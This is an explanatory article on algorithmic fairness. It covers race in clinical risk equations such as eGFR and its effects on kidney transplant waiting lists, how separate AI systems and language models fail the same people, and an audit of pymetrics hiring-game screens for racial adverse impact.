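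Even when a score's label is perfect, injustice may have caused the difference in base rates between groups. Black men have the highest lung-cancer rates of any group of men in the United States, and researchers attribute this to causes such as worse access to healthcare and greater exposure to carcinogens. An accurate score will reflect the effects of those conditions as higher risk. Whether that is objectionable depends largely on how the score is used. In cancer screening, a higher score brings extra care to people harmed by earlier injustice, while in a bail hearing it can add detention to any disadvantages that raised the risk. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between scores that lead to penalties and those that help probation officers offer support, where a high score may be an advantage.

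### Leaving out race or sex

Deleting race and sex from the inputs is a common response, but it may not remove the gaps between groups, because other inputs, such as the number of previous arrests, can act as proxies. COMPAS does not use race, and the gaps in Broward County appeared anyway.

Deleting a characteristic can also make a score less well calibrated, as in the earlier example of the lender that couldn't see applicants' group. In Broward County, 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

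Developers can sometimes replace race with something closer to the cause. An older US equation for the risk of heart disease and stroke included race. Its successor, PREVENT, leaves race out and can use a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code. According to Coots and colleagues, its developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black patients. Another team estimated that switching to PREVENT would reduce the number of US adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs by about 17 million, and that the change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. Some of those affected may lose a treatment they need. But the older equation overestimated risk in every group, so many others may be better off without the drugs.

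### The kidney-function equation

One prominent dispute over race in a medical formula concerns estimates of kidney function. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is complicated and expensive, so doctors usually calculate an estimate, called eGFR, from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail.

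In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. To correct for this, the equation widely used in US laboratories from 2009 multiplied a Black patient's estimated GFR by 1.159. In 2021, a national working group recommended a version refitted without race.

The multiplier mattered most near a cutoff. Patients on the US transplant list can begin building up waiting time when they start dialysis or their eGFR falls to 20. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 20.7 if he is Black and 17.9 if he is not, so only the non-Black man would qualify without dialysis. The 2021 equation gives 19.1 for both, so both would qualify.

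Neither equation is accurate for everyone. In a comparison with direct measurements in 4,050 people, the 2009 equation was too high by a median of 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 units for others. Some hospitals had dropped the race multiplier from that equation, which made the estimate 7.1 units too low for Black patients. The 2021 equation, which leaves out race, was 3.6 units too low for Black participants, an error of about the same size as the 2009 equation's but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, the overestimate rose from 0.5 to 3.9 units.

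The new errors can affect patients' care because laboratories also use eGFR to diagnose kidney disease. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* cites a projection that the change would increase diagnoses by 11% among Black adults in the United States and reduce them by 20% among other adults. In *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of the patients studied no longer met the criteria for kidney disease, which could delay their referral to a specialist. The effect was much smaller among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, where *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found almost complete agreement between the old and new equations on who had the disease.

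A better measurement may remove much of the conflict. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that compared estimated filtration rates with direct measurements. For Black participants, errors from equations based on creatinine ranged from 9.0 units too high to 12.3 units too low. Equations based on cystatin C, a protein in the blood, need no race term, and their average error was 0.5 units for Black participants and 0.1 for others. Results still varied from study to study.

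### What happened on the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old race-based equation had delayed. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after.

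| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of new listings | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Black candidates listed before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Black share of transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who got a kidney before starting dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Black candidates' chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year | 23.7% | 26.9% |

All the changes are in the intended direction. The chance of a transplant within a year rose by 3.2 percentage points for Black candidates and by 3.3 points for Asian candidates, whom the old multiplier had never affected, but by only 1.2 points for White candidates. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the ban caused these changes, and this one can't separate the ban's effects from those of the return of waiting time, which also falls in the second period.

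A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* better isolates the effect of the second policy. It tested whether the trend among 181,314 candidates changed when the policy began. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 people got waiting time back by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. That is large compared with the average wait for a kidney, which is three to five years according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect, while the change for other candidates was 0.6 and not statistically significant. Rates then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 a month in both groups. This parallel decline suggests that Black candidates kept their improvement relative to others, although ConsultantLive describes the gains as stalling. SRTR, the national transplant registry, also found a rise among Black candidates that didn't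 occur among similar non-Black candidates.

Many patients could not benefit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received a correction. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed as proof, and nine had died. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the year after the requirement began, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. The policy also did not help people whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant. In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether patients could bring a class action over the old equation, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

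### The case for and against race-aware models

Supporters of race-aware models argue that patients need accurate estimates, whatever causes the differences between groups. Coots and colleagues consider the older kidney equations largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients. They warn that an equation that makes Black patients look sicker than they are may get some of them onto the transplant list but expose others to unnecessary treatment. Policymakers who want kidneys distributed more equally could change the allocation rules instead of the estimate. The accuracy claim is open to dispute, because Yan and colleagues found that race-based equations often overestimated Black patients' kidney function.

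Opponents argue that race is a social category covering very different people, so one multiplier will be wrong for many of them. A race term also often stands in for circumstances that the developers didn't measure, and these may differ elsewhere. In the data behind one US heart-failure score, Black patients were less likely than others to die in hospital. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in those data may have had unusually good access to care. At a hospital serving poorer patients, the same score could underestimate Black patients' risk of death and direct intensive care away from those who need it.

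Predictions based on race can influence the advice people get. A US calculator estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a previous caesarean, and it gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than otherwise similar White women. Critics suspected that this made doctors less likely to encourage Black and Hispanic women to try. A newer version that doesn't use race is about as accurate overall, but its developers did not report how accurate it is for each group.

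British medicine has no single rule on whether to include ethnicity in its formulas. The QRISK3 heart-risk score includes it, but Zhao and colleagues note that British critics have questioned the ethnicity correction in kidney equations because it may affect who is referred to specialists or considered for a transplant.

The benefit of including race may be smaller than the gain in accuracy suggests. Coots and colleagues used survey data on about 18,000 Americans to train two simple models that predict diabetes from age and body mass index, one of which also used race and ethnicity. The model without race was badly calibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. But at the recommended threshold for a blood test, a 1.5% risk, the two models' predictions led to the same advice for 94% of people. Including race increased the net benefit by 0.2% on the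 team's simplified measure, because most of the people whose advice changed were close to the threshold, where a test does about as much good as harm. Even a small harm from stigma, or from encouraging the belief that racial differences in health are biological, could therefore outweigh the benefit, though the team did not try to measure such harms.

This reasoning depends on the threshold marking a point of indifference, which the eGFR cutoff for the transplant list does not. A patient just below 20 can begin to build up priority for a scarce organ, while one just above has to wait until their kidneys get worse, so a small error in the estimate can matter a great deal.

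## Why do separate systems fail the same people?

The simplest reason separate institutions make the same mistake is that they use the same formula. A patient who doubted a kidney estimate in 2015 could have gone to another hospital, but its laboratory would probably have used the same equation. Institutions with their own systems can still make the same mistakes, because those systems may have learned from the same records, started from the same base model or been trained to predict the same flawed label.

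### Measuring shared failure

Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 16% of applicants (0.4 × 0.4) get two rejections. If the employers use the same model with the same cutoff, 40% do. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure outcome homogenisation by comparing the observed rate with the rate under independence:

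homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here k is the number of systems and each f is one system's failure rate. The ratio is 1 for the independent employers and 0.40 ÷ 0.16, or 2.5, for those that share a model. It would be 0 if nobody got two rejections. A failure can be a rejection or a wrong prediction, but counting wrong predictions requires knowing the right answer.

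Comparing groups can entirely miss that separate models fail the same people. Suppose there are four people, two from each of two groups, and two models that are each wrong about one person in each group. If both models are wrong about the same two people, half of the people get wrong results from both models. We would expect a quarter if the models' errors were independent, so the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 2. But each model fails 50% of each group, so the ratio calculated from those group rates is only 1.

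The highest possible ratio also depends on how often the systems fail. It is 2.5 for two systems that each fail 40% of people, and 20 for two that each fail 5%. Accurate systems may therefore have a high ratio even when few people are failed by both.

### What systems can have in common

The most direct link between separate systems is a shared vendor. HireVue, which sells hiring software, said in 2021 that 700 companies used its products, including over 30% of the Fortune 100 (cited by Bommasani and colleagues). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants whom one vendor's algorithms screened for many employers. Employers that share a vendor may still reach different decisions, because the vendor may customise the model for each client, and clients may combine the score with other information.

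Language models add some randomness, so two employers using the same one may get different answers about the same applicant, but this only partly reduces shared errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

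Vendors that write their own software may still train it on the same records. Lenders with different formulas, for example, will all struggle with a credit file that contains one account and one missed payment. Many firms also adapt the same foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to their own tasks. Any blind spot in the original may carry over into the adapted versions.

Finally, developers may choose to predict the same thing. Companies that separately train health scores to predict cost will all tend to underrate the needs of patients who have trouble getting care, even if the companies share no code or data. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, because of structural biases, equally accurate models may all rate some of the same qualified people as risky, so switching from one model to another would not help them.

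AI assistants could spread the same modelling choices among developers who never meet. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for risk models in child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose 40% of children in one kind of household would come to harm without help and 10% with it. If an agency helps 80% of these children, the records will show harm in 16% of cases. Children in another kind of household who face a 20% risk with or without help will therefore appear to be in more danger. A model trained on these records will direct help towards the children who benefit less from it.

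Under suitable assumptions, a developer can avoid this error by training only on people who did not get help. Without guidance in the prompt, none of the first six language models corrected for it in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers, 2% of their healthcare answers and 78% of their employment answers. Complete instructions raised the rate to 99–100% across the whole study. Some answers mentioned the problem in the text but did not correct for it in the code.

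Zhang and Coston did not test whether the resulting risk models would fail the same people. But two hospitals that gave different assistants the same bare request would probably get the same faulty target, and their analysts might not correct it. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

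### Testing shared data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems with shared components will more often fail the same people. They first tested it on training data, using one dataset of 1,000 German credit contracts and another of US census survey records on 3.6 million people. A third dataset, on law students, appears in the paper's appendix.

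Separate models predicted different things about each person. With the census data, one model predicted whether the person had a job, another predicted their income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether they had health insurance. A person counted as a systemic failure if all three models were wrong about them. The experiment was therefore more like a person dealing with three different institutions than applying to three similar employers.

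The researchers compared two ways of supplying the data. In one, all the models trained on the same sample of people. In the other, each model trained on its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. They repeated the comparison with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

Models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often than models that did not. Error rates were almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because the number of people whom every model gets wrong is small and varies from one trial to the next. In the census data, the ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1.

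As the samples grew, the difference between sharing training data and not sharing it disappeared. Statistical theory predicts this, since two large samples from one population contain nearly the same patterns. Using separate datasets therefore has a limited effect. Two national lenders with millions of different customers may still train very similar models if the same social conditions shaped both sets of records.

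The results for shared base models were mixed. The researchers used celebrity photographs to train one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. Some pairs started from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others started from scratch. Under the hypothesis, the pairs built on CLIP should have shared more failures, but the pairs trained from scratch shared the most. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that models trained only on the celebrity photographs learned the quirks of that dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected against them. If so, a shared foundation model can sometimes reduce shared failures by replacing a narrower source the systems would otherwise have shared.

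The way developers adapted the base model also mattered. Adding a simple classifier to an unchanged CLIP led to more shared failures than retraining all its internal weights. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model that the team adapted to four text-sorting tasks. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, produced about as much homogenisation as retraining them all. Counting shared weights is therefore a poor way to predict how often two systems will fail together.

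### Commercial systems

In these experiments, the researchers built their own models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) instead examined commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. Three services identified emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. From 2020 to 2022, an earlier audit had recorded their answers on 11 datasets.

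In all 11 datasets, the three services all failed on the same item more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures can be calculated from the separate and joint failure rates in the paper.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | Expected to defeat all three | Actually defeated all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
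| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |
| Chinese takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

The ratio is more than four times as high for the takeaway reviews as for the spoken digits, mostly because the services made fewer errors on the reviews. In both cases, when the most accurate service got an item wrong, the other two both got it wrong as well about 59% of the time. That percentage is more informative than the ratio for someone whose voice the best service cannot recognise.

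When a service improved, it seldom got better at the items that every service got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. It correctly judged 78 reviews that all three services had misjudged, but it also began to misjudge 78 others that the other two already got wrong. Across all the cases in which a service improved, items that both of its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of its improvement.

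Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy. The doctors' results overlapped even more than the models' did, so replacing people with software does not necessarily make mistakes more uniform. But the doctors' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone, whereas both models failed together on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often.

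The study could not establish why the commercial services failed on the same items, because the makers disclose little about how they build the services. Shared training data, similar designs and the difficulty of those items could all have contributed.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied far more systems, using two public leaderboards that rank language models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions.

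Two good models will often agree because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

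Some of this overlap comes from models sharing a developer or an architecture. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between those with the same architecture, with other recorded features held constant. But one model from Google and another from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

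More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The paper estimates how often two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer on HELM when both are wrong. The rate is about 52% if each model is one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be the same.

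For a test closer to hiring, the team had 20 models score how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They also scored 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand and measured how much each model's scores differed from theirs. These differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models. This figure probably overstates how much the models share errors, because any mistake in a human score makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

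The researchers then simulated 20 employers that use these scores to fill the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, each would reject 75% of applicants, but only 0.3% would be rejected by all 20 (0.75²⁰). When the employers used a varied mix of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. This share was somewhat higher when every employer used a model from the same company, or when each used one of the latest models. When all of them used one model, they interviewed the same quarter of applicants, so the other 75% got no interview.

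But if 20 employers wanted the same skills and judged applicants perfectly, they would also exclude 75% of them, because they would all interview the same best quarter. The simulation shows that using different language models does not make employers' decisions independent, but the exclusion rate alone cannot show how many rejections were mistakes.

In another simulation, each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Among the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model gave the most highly rated applicants the worst chance of being hired. The latest models gave them the best chance. A random mix of models would have been more diverse, but the latest models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

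Applicants who did get jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all employers used the same model, which makes it harder to say whether monoculture lowers welfare. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With random choices, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but with a single shared model they were only about twice as likely, because most of the extra applications led to the same decision.

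The newest models in the hiring tests date from 2024. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models' predictions were clearly similar, but they rarely all failed the same person, and rewording the prompt produced some variety within a single model. This is compatible with Kim's results, because two models can share most of their errors while at least one of the other 48 gives a different answer. How much this protects an applicant depends on how many of those models local employers use.

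### Shared judgement and shared prejudice

Hiring models might agree because they have all learned to recognise good applicants, or because they share a prejudice. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) separated the two explanations by testing ten language models from different companies. The researchers compared each model's base version, which has learned only to continue text, with its post-trained version, which follows instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for a job. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, but did not change the qualifications.

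An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of applicants. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

Most of the increase appeared to come from shared judgements of merit. After post-training, differences in skills, job titles and degrees explained more of the models' choices. The average correlation between two models' choices, ignoring demographic changes, rose by 0.38. The correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09, but this was enough to affect who was excluded. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants in the older group and 14.5% in the younger group. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, while the shifts for race and sex came mainly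 from a few outliers.

In three models that AI2, a research institute, released at successive stages of training, the age bias grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. The models' ability to judge qualifications also improved most at that stage, so skipping it would remove much of the accuracy that makes them useful to employers.

### How much agreement should we expect?

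If the law requires a licence for a certain job and 40% of applicants don't have one, two employers that check carefully will both reject exactly those people. The homogenisation ratio is then 2.5, the same as if both employers used one faulty model that rejected 40% of applicants. Counting only errors avoids this confusion, but some cases may be hard for any system to get right, so unrelated systems could still make the same errors.

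Toups and colleagues calculated how much shared failure difficulty alone could explain. Suppose three systems each have a 20% error rate, and a quarter of the items are hard. Each system gets 60% of the hard items wrong and 6.7% of the easy ones, and their errors are independent within each category. All three then fail on 5.4% of items, almost 7 times the 0.8% expected if every item were equally difficult.

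To match the commercial data, roughly a quarter of the items would have to be hard, with error rates two to five times the average. Toups and colleagues consider these values extreme. They also found photographs of faces that all three services misclassified, even though all or most of the human labellers agreed on the emotion. They kept independence as their baseline because an item's difficulty depends on who or what is classifying it. A voice recording may be hard for three speech recognisers only because none of them was trained on the speaker's accent.

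Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how strongly the choice of baseline affects the results. Garg had also worked on the Kim study, and the new paper re-analyses the same two leaderboards. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory:

chance that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after fitting this formula counts as excess agreement.

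When Jo and colleagues treated all items as equally difficult, they found strong excess correlation, as earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Their analysis treats each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If the models all share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which showed almost no excess correlation when analysed alone. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer the supposedly hard questions. The same thing happened with 40 closely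 related models that predicted people's incomes from census data.

The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide in advance which causes of agreement they regard as innocent. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines and investigating any differences.

Jo and colleagues could not tell from the HELM results whether the models are too alike or the questions merely vary in difficulty. The Hugging Face results were clearer. The models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had developed them and which model family they came from. The clusters did not match the models' overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among the Hugging Face models.

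For hiring, the right baseline depends on the question. An applicant with an unusual career may be hard for every screening model to assess, and a baseline that allows for difficulty would treat the resulting rejections as expected. That is reasonable for a researcher studying whether the rejections happened because employers share a vendor, but it would be a mistake for a regulator counting how many capable people cannot get an interview, because those applicants are shut out whatever the cause.

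## What do hiring data show?

Most of the evidence on shared failures comes from models that researchers trained or queried themselves. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues instead followed real applicants from one employer to the next. Their data come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, and cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information, but it could not change or block their findings.

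### From a game to a rejection

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. In one game, the player pops balloons. The models' inputs include only data on how people play, not their name, race, sex or age.

To build a model for a position, pymetrics compares the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer with those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how closely they resemble the employees. The software recommends those who score above 0.5, who made up 58.2% of applicants on average. A typical position attracted 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the software did not recommend. The researchers therefore count a missing recommendation as a rejection.

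The label here is whether someone already has the job, which is used as a proxy for doing it well. Suppose 80% of a bank's analysts play the balloon game cautiously, compared with 50% of people in the database. If the training data contain equal numbers from each group, a cautious player has a 62% chance of being an analyst (0.8 ÷ 1.3) and an incautious one has a 29% chance (0.2 ÷ 0.7). The software will recommend every cautious applicant and nobody else, whether or not caution makes someone a better analyst. If 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants play cautiously, the impact ratio is 0.75, so the screen fails the four-fifths rule even though it uses no information about race.

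In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that the games measure behaviour that is a proxy for race. She says people at the poverty line may treat risk very differently from people who have never missed a meal. She also suspects that the workforces used for training were not very diverse. But the researchers tested neither explanation, and Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence.

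### Passing overall, failing by position

The company had already published an audit that combined applications from all its clients and found no gap large enough to attract legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

US guidelines, however, called for assessing each job separately, because their purpose was to identify discrimination by a particular employer. The researchers therefore repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. A position failed for a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. With several hundred tests, some would fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to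 5%.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions that failed | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) failed for Black applicants. Luck cannot explain much of the pattern, since it would have produced failures for White applicants too. The data showed little sign of a similar problem for women, for whom 1.75% of positions failed.

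The failing positions received a disproportionate share of applications from Black candidates partly because some positions attract far more people than others. Positions with more applicants are also more likely to fail the test, because a larger sample makes a given gap easier to distinguish from chance.

The 25.9% figure counts all applications to positions that failed, including many that succeeded. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed. That is 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants. The trade publication HR Dive notes that Asian applicants had the largest shortfall. It was 29,320 applications, but only 3.8% of their total, because they had sent about five times as many applications as Black applicants.

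A small example shows how pooling can hide a failing position:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 0.97 |

The finance job fails badly. But more of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where most applicants are accepted, and this brings their overall acceptance rate close to the White applicants' rate.

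Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), written by the researchers, gives a different example, in which the software favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out. Such large reversals must have been rare at pymetrics, because only four positions failed for White applicants. Smaller reversals and differences in where people applied may have contributed.

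### Auditing one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law aimed directly at hiring algorithms, may encourage auditors to pool the data instead. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of the data. The EEOC has since voted to rescind the federal guidelines behind the job-by-job standard, though this doesn't make pooled figures more informative.

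Many positions have too few applicants to give a reliable result when tested separately. At pymetrics, 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test how Black applicants fared. An auditor could report separate results for positions with enough applicants and pooled results for groups of similar jobs elsewhere. The pooled jobs would have to be closely matched, because even pooling within broad occupational groups hid most of the failures in this study.

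Missing information about race is the main weakness of these results. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions, and they are probably right. But the impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

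The study also applies a US standard to worldwide hiring. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country live in the United States, and the most common city is London. US law may therefore not have applied to many of the positions that failed the test. Even for an American employer, failing would only have been a reason to investigate. The researchers could not tell whether the games predict good work, or whether another method would have served the employer equally well with less effect on Black applicants.

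It is also unclear why the company's precautions did not prevent the failures. The company tries to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers it had funded found that training did constrain the seven models they inspected. One possibility is that a model can pass a test on people in the company's database and still fail on the people who apply for a particular job. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

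### Rejected everywhere

The same data can show whether one vendor turns the same people away from different employers. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied for exactly four, 10% were recommended for none of them. Of the 522 who applied for exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) were recommended for none.

Interpreting these rates requires knowing what independent decisions would produce. If every position had the overall average rejection rate of 41.8% and decisions were independent, 3.1% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them (0.418⁴), as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate, so their baseline differs somewhat. The observed rate of systemic rejection was significantly above their baseline for every number of applications.

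Sometimes the cause was that two employers used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that shared one. More often, different models assessed the same game results. Twelve games are common to all positions, and pymetrics stores the results and reuses them for 330 days. An applicant who plays badly because of a headache or a noisy room will be judged on those results in every application that uses pymetrics during that time.

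The applicants' own behaviour may account for some of the excess. People who find a job usually stop applying, so people who keep failing will be overrepresented among those who reach ten applications. This would raise the observed rate even if every employer decided independently. The effect may be small, since most people whom the software recommends still don't get the job.

A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Pymetrics produced results for 939 applicants. No applicant was rejected by every model, and even the least successful got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11%.

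Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to the models that had assessed them, plus any that had assessed another applicant to the same positions. These sets averaged 145 models. The researchers picked models at random from each person's set and counted how many people were rejected by all of them. The share fell below 0.1% once people applied to 25 models, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

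A few applicants who get low scores from almost every model account for this difference. If 11% of models would recommend an applicant, the chance that 25 randomly chosen models would all reject them is about 6%. If 58% would recommend them, the chance is practically zero. The figure of 25 therefore depends on a small number of people in a sample of 939, and 0.1% of that sample is less than one person. It is also a poor guide to how many applications a typical applicant needs.

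A recommendation is also only the first step. Neither the real data nor the simulation shows who got an interview or a job. Some clients divide the recommended applicants into further bands, and most clients probably use other tests as well. To get an offer, an applicant may have to apply much more widely than the simulation suggests.

### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Applicants differ, so some might be rejected everywhere even if all employers used separate methods. Bommasani and colleagues looked for evidence of this in data from an experiment that economists had run for another purpose. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They sent most jobs four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair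 and a distinctively White name on the other.

Kline and colleagues randomly assigned names to résumés and found that employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. After adjusting for other traits, the gap was 2.1 percentage points. Because the names were assigned randomly, the gap must be a response to the names. It varied considerably between companies, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and estimated that employers did so in at least 7% of all jobs. This estimate measures something different from the 10.6% of positions that failed at pymetrics, where applicants from different groups also played the games differently.

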